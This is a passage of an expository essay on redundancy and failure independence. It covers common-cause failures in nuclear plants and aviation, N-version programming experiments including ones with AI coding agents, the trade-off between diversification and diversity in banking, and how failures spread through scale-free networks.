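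More generally, extra parts make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who tried in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to explain why some technologies keep producing disasters despite their safety devices. Perrow singled out two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, and that adding safety devices may make one more likely because it adds complexity.

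One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Its builders had added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel for safety. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the main supply of water to the steam generators failed and three emergency pumps started, two electric and one driven by steam, but no water got through for eight minutes because valves on both supply lines had been left shut. The shut valves illustrate how easily backups can fail together, but most of the damage that followed came from a stuck relief valve, which the operators misunderstood.

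Sagan's other two objections concern people more than machines. People who know that somebody else is also responsible may take less care, or leave the task to others entirely. And people who feel protected by a backup may take greater risks.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows the danger of relying on a backup that can fail for the same reason as the main part. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings to hold in hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold weather would stop the rings from sealing properly. Their managers nevertheless recommended a launch, arguing in part that the second ring would seal if the first did not. But the cold had stiffened both rings, neither sealed the joint that failed, and all seven astronauts died.

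Sagan doesn't claim that redundancy always backfires, and a simple calculation suggests when it will. Suppose that each added unit has a 0.00001 chance of causing a disaster by itself. In the beta-factor example, the second unit lowers the chance of total failure by 0.0094, nearly a thousand times the risk it adds. The third lowers it by about 0.00009, which is still more than the added risk. The fourth lowers it by less than 0.000001, so it does more harm than good. Sagan's argument is therefore much weaker against a first backup than against adding more units of the same kind.

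Carelessness also has to be quite severe to cancel out the benefit of a second person. If one careful inspector misses 10 per cent of faults, two equally careful inspectors working independently miss 1 per cent. For the pair to do worse than the single inspector, each would have to miss more than about 32 per cent. That could happen, particularly if each assumes the other has already looked.

The concern that backups encourage risk-taking is harder to dismiss. If confidence in the backup led operators to take risks that doubled each unit's failure probability to 0.02, a pair with β at 0.05 would fail with a probability of about 0.0014, roughly a seventh of the risk with one careful unit. This assumes that the added risk-taking doesn't also raise β. At Challenger, confidence in the second ring encouraged a launch in the conditions most likely to make both rings fail.

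The record at American nuclear plants gives some reason to think that Perrow was too pessimistic. Ma and Kvarfordt count 164 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. The plants didn't achieve this by removing backups, and closures can't explain much of the fall because most of the reactors were still running. The figures cover equipment failures rather than bad decisions, and a few quiet decades can't rule out another Fukushima. Still, the fall suggests that engineers can find and remove many shared causes.

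Ma and Kvarfordt also sorted the failures by the kind of measure that could have prevented them. Better maintenance ranked first, and diversity ranked fourth overall and third among the failures that disabled every unit in a group. A single operator can therefore make some of the most effective changes with the equipment it already has.

Airlines learned from a flight between Miami and Nassau in May 1983 that the same maintenance mistake can disable all of a jet's engines. Mechanics had left the rubber seals off a part in all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three leaked oil. The crew shut down one engine, and the other two then failed. They restarted the first and landed safely. For airlines that fly twin-engine jets on long routes far from an airport, American rules now generally forbid the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit,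 unless a second qualified person supervises. This makes one mechanic's mistake less likely to stop both engines, even if they are identical.

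## Whether different designs fail independently

Sending a different mechanic to each engine helps only if the mechanics tend to make different mistakes. Premise 4 rests on the same assumption about designs. Software is a good place to test it, because researchers can ask dozens of people to write the same program and run every version on a million inputs. Programs also don't wear out, so their failures come from mistakes in design.

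### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions on the same input and uses the answer that most of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to backup hardware, but the idea is much older. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that Charles Babbage recommended using two computers, meaning two people, for the same calculation.

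If the versions failed independently, taking a majority vote among them would greatly reduce errors. If three programs each failed once in a thousand uses, at least two would be wrong together, and so decide the vote, only about three times in a million.

Independence would also make very reliable software much easier to certify. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails at most once in a thousand uses, testers need to run it about 4,600 times without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. For a limit of once in a million uses, they would need about 4.6 million runs. But if two programs failed independently, and the system needed only one of them to work, testers could show that each fails at most once in a thousand uses and multiply the two rates to get one in a million.

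### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams working separately do not necessarily fail independently. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make the others fail too.

Their model imagines all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from these fails on input x. Two teams working separately amount to two separate random picks, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the programs will meet in use gives

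P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average chance that one program fails, so E[θ]² is the chance that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

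Suppose a randomly chosen program has a 0.001 chance of failing on each easy input and a 0.091 chance on each hard one, and that 90 per cent of inputs are easy. One program then fails 1 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01). Two programs fail together 0.083 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091²), about eight times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Still, a system that needs only one of the two to work would fail about one-twelfth as often as a single program.

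When one of these programs fails, there is a 91 per cent chance that the input was hard, so the chance that the other program fails too is 8.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The beta-factor model attributes joint failures to a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, joint failures occur even though the teams share only the problem they are trying to solve.

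The same reasoning applies outside software, with weeks in place of inputs and suppliers in place of programs. Two factories with different owners and different machinery are both more likely to fail in a week with a hurricane than in a calm one.

Adding versions to a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they used invented figures. In one example, a vote among five versions cut failures by a factor of about 100. If the versions had failed independently, it would have cut them by a factor of more than 100,000, and five versions rather than 17 would have been enough to get below one failure in a billion.

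### Methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and

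P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the table below, method A is from the earlier example. Method B is just as reliable on average, but the inputs that are hard for it are the ones that are easy for A.

| Chance of failure | On 90% of inputs | On 10% of inputs | Overall |
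|---|---|---|---|
| One program by method A | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| One program by method B | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Two programs by method A, together | 0.000001 | 0.008281 | 0.000829 |
| One program by each method, together | 0.000011 | 0.000091 | 0.000019 |

The mixed pair fails together about 0.002 per cent of the time, which is five times better than independence.

Nobody knows how to reliably make the failures of different programs negatively correlated. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Mixing methods can still help when the correlation is positive. If the methods are equally good and the system needs only one working version, two programs written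 by different methods should on average do at least as well as two written by the same method.

A majority vote among different programs can fail more often than a vote among identical copies. Suppose that program A gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on inputs 1 and 2, program B on inputs 2 and 3, and program C on inputs 1 and 3. On each input, two programs are wrong and outvote the one that is right. The vote therefore fails on all three inputs, while three identical copies of any one of these programs would fail on only two.

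### The Knight-Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, some safety-critical systems already relied on separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. Knight and Leveson describe these systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people working separately would still make the same mistakes.

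To test whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to check up to 100 radar points against 15 conditions, mostly geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong.

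Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction (z = 100.51), and any z above 2.33 would have been enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

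In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits students had picked up at one university. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact mathematics but can go wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

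Avizienis and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming rather than N-version programming as its inventors intended it. They said that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate, and their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. The average failure rate in one of the critics' experiments was 27 per cent, though its test cases may have been unusually hard.

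More importantly, they found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence at all. The critics had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The critics' latest specification also prescribed the algorithms, leaving the teams less room to differ. A NASA team that included one of the critics also rejected independence after an experiment with 20 programs.

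The critics had a stronger argument about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a 20-program experiment in which some shared faults affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

Michael Lyu, one of the critics, later took part in an experiment whose results were much closer to independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report on 34 student teams in Hong Kong, who wrote the program from NASA's experiment using a corrected specification. The programs had to pass about 1,200 tests rather than 200. On a further 100,000 inputs, only four programs failed, and they failed in pairs 57 times, where independence would give about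 63. But the pairs varied widely. One pair failed together 25 times, against about eight expected, while another never did, against about 17 expected. Four faulty programs are too few to show that careful work produces independence, but that work did leave few failures of any kind.

Even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting helped a lot. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, and the average vote among three programs failed about 40 times. In NASA's experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent. One poor program accounted for half the failures in Knight and Leveson's data, but the others still averaged about 358, roughly nine times as many as the average trio. Some trios, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

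### Programs written by AI

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, which has helped confine the method to specialised uses such as aircraft and railways. AI coding agents, which write and test software from written instructions, make extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the Knight-Leveson specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs produced no errors on a million random inputs.

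Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). The ratio would be higher without one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected if failures were independent.

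The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The programs failed most often on two of the 15 conditions, which both check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, it can be far bigger. Changing the model or language often made no difference. In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like bad geometry.

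They then tried voting with all 17,296 possible trios of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the other 47 programs average about 173 failures, and trios drawn from them average somewhere between 112 and 140, so voting cuts failures by roughly a fifth to a third instead of about two thirds.

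The circle mistake survived the voting because too many programs shared it. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 had this fault, the chance that a random program had it would be 37.5 per cent. The chance that a random trio contained at least two of them, enough to win the vote, would be about 31 per cent. In fact, 31.5 per cent of trios failed at least once, and the worst failed 419 times.

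Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. Among the remaining faulty programs, about 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was about 72 per cent.

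A single program had an average reliability, meaning its chance of passing every test for a problem, of 0.88. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43 and 44 per cent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the figures were 27 per cent with three versions and 24 per cent with five. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt hardly helped. Versions from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59 per cent of the gain expected under independence with three versions and 69 per cent with five.

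Programs that failed on different inputs often shared an underlying mistake. On one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure. Most of these patterns came from relying on overall features, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

Part of the shortfall is probably the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, since the comparison with independence treats all of a problem's tests of a given kind as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models and deliberately chose problems that the models often got partly wrong. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the best current models fail, but better evidence that mixing models makes failures less alike, though still far from independent.

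### One good version or several

Different designs usually give less protection than they would if they failed independently, but often more than a single version gives. Whether they are worth paying for depends on what else the money could buy. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment, done to commercial standards, in which a second version prevented about 70 per cent of the failures that the main version would have had alone. That may be worth doubling the cost, because a single program gets harder to improve as it gets better. In a large set of problem reports from IBM systems, a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up only about once in 5,000 years. Finding faults like these could easily cost more than writing another program.

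But a buyer who knows which version is best may do better using it alone. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and no combination of models beat it. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Buyers have trouble knowing beforehand which program is bad. All of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 tests, yet one of them later failed 9,656 times. Voting partly protects a buyer against having chosen that program. The same is true of the AI-written programs, where the worst trio failed 419 times and the worst single program 10,469 times. So the fact that one bad program produced much of the average gain doesn't count against voting, at least for a buyer who can't tell which program is bad.

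Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether keeping software teams apart is worth the drawbacks. Airbus used separately written software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one kind of processor. By 2001 there were no reports of a software design fault causing a catastrophic accident in systems with diverse programs, but Littlewood and colleagues thought the evidence too limited to say how much diversity had contributed.

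Keeping development teams completely separate may not be the best policy. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that correcting a specification error for every team removes a likely cause of shared faults. The correction might also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Some communication could therefore make joint failures rarer by improving every version, even if it also makes the versions more alike.

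Knight and Leveson doubted that separate teams would produce enough diversity by chance. They noted that hardware designers study how parts could fail together and then change the designs to prevent it, and suggested that software might need something similar. For the launch program, that could mean noticing that people and AI models often make mistakes in the geometry, and giving each team a different method for solving it.

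## Why safer firms can make a riskier system

Correcting a specification error for every programming team improves each program, but it can also make the programs more alike. Banks face a similar conflict when they spread their risks. Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to home buyers. A run of bad harvests could ruin the first bank, and a fall in house prices could ruin the second. If each bank lends half its money to farmers and half to home buyers, both can probably survive either event. But the two banks now hold the same kinds of loans, so loan losses large enough to ruin one will ruin the other too.

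Diversification means that a firm spreads its own risks, whereas diversity means that firms differ from one another. When the two banks mixed their loans, each spread its risks more widely, but the banks became more alike.

Whether this is a good trade depends on premise 3, that losses are convex. In the earlier example of four designs, each design was as likely to fail when everyone used it as when only a quarter did, so any convexity favoured diversity. Here the identical banks are individually safer, so diversity is better only if the harm from losing both at once is large enough to outweigh that.

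### Two banks and two assets

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the Oxford ecologist Robert May put the problem in its simplest form. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, imagine N banks and N assets whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability, ε, of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, all of them fail together with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, so either all of them fail or none does. The probability that all fail is then

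N^N ε^N / N!

Simple geometry gives this formula for two banks. Suppose that each asset's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than ε. Every possible outcome is a point in a square of area 1. Two specialised banks both fail if both values are below ε, which is a small square in the corner of area ε². A bank with half its money in each asset fails if the two values add up to less than 2ε, which is a triangle in the same corner of area 2ε².

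With ε at 0.01, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Each bank holds one asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Exactly one bank fails | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Both banks fail | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Mixing the assets makes each bank 50 times safer but doubles the chance that both fail. With ten banks and ten assets, mixing would make the failure of all ten banks about 2,800 times more likely, although the probability would still be tiny.

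To say which arrangement is better, we need to know how much worse it is to lose two banks than one. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the regulator's dilemma*, assume that k failures cost society k^s. If s is 1, harm is proportional to the number of failures. If s is 2, two failures cost four times as much as one. The expected costs in the example are then

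separate assets: 0.0198 + 0.0001 × 2^s

identical mixtures: 0.0002 × 2^s

At s = 1, identical banks cost society only a fiftieth as much as different ones. The two costs are equal when 2^s is 198, or s is about 7.6, so identical banks are the better choice unless losing both is nearly 200 times as bad as losing one. The threshold for s rises as failures become rarer, from about 4.2 when ε is 0.1 to about 11 when ε is 0.001.

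Haldane and May present their model as a warning about banks that all do the same thing. The model does show that sameness makes total collapse more likely, but on these numbers complete separation would be the better choice only if the harm were extraordinarily convex, growing far faster than the number of banks that fail.

### When one bad asset can sink the mixture

The result depends heavily on how bad the worst losses can be. Suppose a bank can absorb losses of up to 10 per cent of its assets. If it holds only farm loans, it fails when they lose more than 10 per cent. If farm loans are half its assets and the other half keeps its value, it fails only when the farm loans lose more than 20 per cent. So mixing protects the bank from a loss of 15 per cent on its farm loans but not from a loss of 30 per cent.

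In the model with the square and the triangle, one asset can never ruin a mixed bank by itself, because both have to do badly. Beale and colleagues instead assumed heavy-tailed losses, so extreme losses are much more common than under a bell curve. If about half of the losses that would ruin a bank holding one asset are more than twice as large as needed to ruin it, mixing two assets makes a bank no safer, because each asset is half as likely to ruin it but there are now two that could.

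The table below repeats the calculation for four patterns of loss, each set so that a bank holding one asset has a 1 per cent chance of failure. Student's t is a family of bell-shaped curves whose tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom gets smaller.

| How asset values vary | Chance that a mixed bank fails | Separate assets cost less if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a range | 0.0002 | 7.6 |
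| Normal bell curve | 0.0005 | 5.6 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.0033 | 2.6 |
| Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | 0.01 | 1 |

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about tails. With the thinnest tails, separate assets are better only if losing both banks is about 200 times as bad as losing one, but with the heaviest, it only has to be more than twice as bad. This is why Beale and colleagues could find that diversity tends to reduce the cost to society whenever s is above 1, even though Haldane and May's formula seems to set a much higher threshold.

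Kobayashi (2013), in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, reran the comparison with a 10 per cent chance of failure, s set to 4, and as many assets as banks. With 3 degrees of freedom, separate assets were better for any system of fewer than 30 banks, but with a normal curve, mixtures were better once there were more than four banks. The number of banks matters because it is also the number of independent assets, and a mixture of 30 assets is much safer than a mixture of two.

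Evidence can partly settle which pattern is realistic. Kobayashi cites evidence that Student's t distributions approximate the returns on American companies' shares. The assumption that assets are independent is harder to defend, since a recession hurts farmers and home buyers alike. But a disaster that ruins every asset would ruin both banks under either arrangement, so it adds about the same harm to each and hardly affects which arrangement is better.

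### The regulator's dilemma

Real banks are neither identical nor completely different, so Beale and colleagues describe a banking system with two numbers. One is the distance, D, which measures how much the banks differ. The distance between two banks is half the sum of the absolute differences between their portfolio shares in each asset, and D is the average over all pairs. It is 0 if every bank holds the same mixture and 1 if no two banks have any asset in common.

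The imbalance, G, measures how far the banks as a group are from holding equal amounts of every asset. For each asset, take the gap between the banks' average share and an equal share, and add up the gaps. In the example of the farm and house lenders:

| Farm share of each bank's loans | Distance, D | Imbalance, G |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 |
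| 100% and 100% | 0 | 1 |

The two numbers distinguish good reasons for similarity from bad ones. The banks in the top row are as similar to each other as those in the bottom row, but the top two are alike because both are well diversified, while the bottom two have made the same bet.

If the assets are independent and equally risky, and mixing them makes a bank safer, each bank is safest when D and G are both 0. But a regulator who makes each bank as safe as possible also makes the banks more likely to fail together, so society may be better off with a larger D. Beale and colleagues call this conflict the regulator's dilemma.

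Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, found the same conflict in a model where two banks can exchange part of their assets. He concluded that full diversification is undesirable if a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, worked out the probabilities for any size of exchange. If each bank swaps a fraction r of its asset for the other's, where r is between ε and one half, then

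P(a particular bank fails) = ε² / (2r(1 − r))

P(both fail) = ε² / (1 − r)

With ε at 0.01, swapping a tenth reduces each bank's chance of failure from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, while the chance that both fail rises only from 0.01 to 0.011 per cent. Swapping half cuts each bank's chance of failure further, to 0.02 per cent, but raises the chance that both fail to 0.02 per cent as well. Swapping beyond the first tenth therefore accounts for most of the added systemic risk but little of the reduction in each bank's own risk.

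This changes the lesson of the two-bank example, which compared only the extremes. If k failures cost k^s, these formulas imply that swapping a fraction 1 / (1 + √(2^s − 1)) minimises the expected cost. That fraction is one half if s is 1, about 37 per cent if s is 2 and about 27 per cent if s is 3. So even with thin tails, any convexity makes it worth keeping some difference between the banks. The gain can be modest, though, as the best partial exchange lowers the expected cost by about 7 per cent when s is 2 and about 17 per cent when s is 3, compared with identical banks.

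The best arrangement may also treat similar banks differently. Kobayashi looked at five banks, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing if it held a single asset. When the banks didn't lend to one another, society did best if one bank diversified and the other four each held a different asset. When they did lend, so that one failure could cause others, it was best for all five to diversify.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but point out that banks and regulators often use a different measure, value at risk. This is the loss a bank should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. By this measure, a reasonably even mixture is usually less risky for each bank. They also show that if the two banks swap equal fractions of their holdings, the chance of a combined loss stays the same.

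This is true, but it doesn't remove the conflict. An equal exchange leaves the combined holdings unchanged and alters only which bank bears which loss. Adding the banks together also assumes that one bank's surplus can cover the other's shortfall, which is hard to arrange in a crisis. The objection does show that a regulator who relies on value at risk could encourage banks to become alike without seeing any increase in risk.

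Banks may also have their own reasons to hold different assets. When many banks have to sell the same asset at once, its price collapses and they all lose more. *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off* (Wagner, 2011) showed that investors who expect this will give up some diversification to avoid holding what everyone else holds. *Systemic Portfolio Diversification* (Capponi and Weber, 2019) found that banks have a stronger incentive to make this trade-off if they differ in how much they borrow. But a bank that considers only its own losses will still ignore the harm that a joint failure does to everyone else.

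VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* proposes making banks hold more capital if their profits or share prices move closely with those of the rest of the sector. Each bank could then choose the cheapest way to be different. But share prices tend to move together in a crisis, so the requirement could become stricter just when banks are short of capital.

### Evidence from American banks

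Haldane and May argue that banks became more alike before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many came to depend on borrowing from financial markets, bought the same kinds of complex securities and managed the risks with the same value-at-risk models. Their evidence that this made the crisis worse is thin. They observe that the five largest banks, which had become more concentrated, were in much more trouble than the five largest hedge funds, but banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways.

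León, Liu and Renneboog (2022), in *Banking Stability*, tested the idea with data from 2000 to 2021 on 74 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. For every quarter, they compared the companies on 365 items from their accounts, such as asset types, salaries and currency contracts. They put each item on a common scale and calculated the distance between each pair of companies. A company's heterogeneity score is its average distance from the others, with larger companies counting for more.

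They compared this score with SRISK, an estimate of how short of capital a company would be if world share prices fell by about 40 per cent in six months. After allowing for size, lasting differences between companies and conditions in each quarter, they found that a company had lower SRISK when it was more unlike the rest. An increase of one standard deviation in heterogeneity went with a reduction in SRISK of $236 million, or about 19 per cent of the average.

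The size of the effect depends a lot on the method. SRISK varies enormously between companies, so León and colleagues also used a transformation that reduces the influence of extreme values. With it, the estimated reduction was only about $59 million. When they also weighted all companies equally in the heterogeneity score, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The results for recessions give the case for diversity less support, even though that is when diversity is supposed to help most. Without the transformation, the relationship reversed, and companies that differed more from the rest had larger expected shortfalls. León and colleagues suggest this may be because governments are less likely to rescue an unusual bank. With the transformation, they found no significant difference between recessions and other times, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

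León, Liu and Renneboog also found that American banks became more alike before the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and again before the pandemic recession of 2020. In 2022 they suggested that growing similarity could be an early warning of recessions. They dropped this from the summary of their revised *Banking Stability* (2023), and wrote instead that similarity may worsen the consequences of a shock. That is more plausible, since similarity between banks didn't cause the pandemic.

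Even the main result is only a correlation. A change of business, for example, might make a company look unusual and also reduce its exposure to a market crash. The heterogeneity score gives each of the 365 items the same weight, so two companies with very different wage bills could look dissimilar while holding the same risky mortgages. SRISK estimates each company's own shortfall in an imagined crash and doesn't measure how often companies fail together. The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that unusual banks are less exposed to a common shock, but it doesn't show how much harm a more diverse banking system would have avoided.

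Regulation may be one reason banks have become more alike. León and colleagues cite Gandhi and Purnanandam (2022), who found that American commercial banks' exposures to risk became more similar after an official stress test in 2013, but found no such change among other financial firms or companies outside finance. This is roughly what we would expect from the regulator's dilemma if banks adjusted their business to pass the same test. Mergers explain only part of the longer trend towards similarity, according to VoxEU's *Sectoral concentration and bank performance*.

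### When losses are convex

The models take the exponent s as given, but in practice it depends on what has failed and who can help. Losses are often convex because the surviving firms have limited spare capacity, as with the flooded drug factory. Similarly, a healthy bank can take over the customers of one failed competitor more easily than those of ten.

Forced sales make bank losses convex for a different reason. Haldane and May observe that an asset's price falls further as more of the banks that hold it fail, so each extra failure also reduces the value of the other banks' assets.

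Convexity can also come from the people who bear the loss. Bimpikis points out in *Inefficient Diversification* (2012) that joint failures can be especially harmful if depositors are risk-averse. A family that splits its savings between two banks can still pay the rent if one bank fails, but losing the second half of its savings would hurt it more than losing the first.

Total losses are roughly proportional to the number of people affected when each failure hurts different people and nobody's loss affects anyone else's. If a mistake in a tax program costs each user a $50 fine, a mistake that affects a million people costs $50 million whether they all use one program or ten. In such cases, diversity does not reduce losses on average.

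Some losses even grow more slowly than the share that fails. Suppose two telephone networks each serve half of a country. If one fails, about three quarters of possible calls are blocked, because both people must be on the working network to connect. If the other fails at the same time, only the remaining quarter is lost. Two separate one-day outages would therefore block one and a half times as many calls as a single day with both networks down. But if the main concern is that somebody on each street can call an ambulance, the loss is convex again, because one working telephone on each street may be enough.

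Failing along with other firms can also be less harmful to a firm's decision-makers than failing alone, even when it is much worse for the public. A bank that fails alone may close, while a government may feel obliged to rescue banks that fail together. León and colleagues mention this as a reason for banks to imitate one another. Managers may also be safer when their rivals fail too, particularly if their pay depends on how they perform compared with those rivals.

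Total failure is the extreme case, because there are no survivors to share the work or help with repairs. The argument for diversity also depends least on the shape of losses in this case. If every asset has fallen far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else, a bank that holds a mixture of them has failed too. The chance of losing every bank therefore can't be higher when each holds a different asset than when all hold the same mixture, whether the tails are thin or heavy.

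How much this matters depends largely on how long recovery takes. In the two-bank example with thin tails, separate assets become better than identical mixtures when losing both banks is 198 times as bad as losing one. Suppose a bank that fails alone reopens within a week because the other helps it. If harm is proportional to the time each bank is closed, a joint failure would have to keep both closed for about 99 weeks to reach that threshold. Most joint failures end sooner. But if nobody is left to restart either bank, the loss could be permanent, and separate assets would be better even with thin tails.

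## How failures spread through networks

Two banks with identical loans can fail together even if they never do business with each other. Failures can also spread through the links between firms. A bank that can't repay its debts weakens the banks that lent to it, and a factory that stops production leaves its customers short of parts. How far a failure spreads depends on which firms deal with each other, so counting suppliers isn't enough to predict it.

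### Networks with hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes had about four. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a scale-free network, in which most nodes have only a few links and a few hubs have a great many.

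They then deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones. In the scale-free network, deleting 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change this average, because almost all of them had few links. Deleting the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. When they kept deleting the most-linked nodes first, the network broke into small pieces once about 18 per cent of its nodes were gone. The network without hubs broke up at about 28 per cent, and the order of deletion hardly mattered.

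Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network run by one organisation. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between those that remained, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. When about 3 per cent had been removed, starting with the best connected, the map broke into disconnected pieces.

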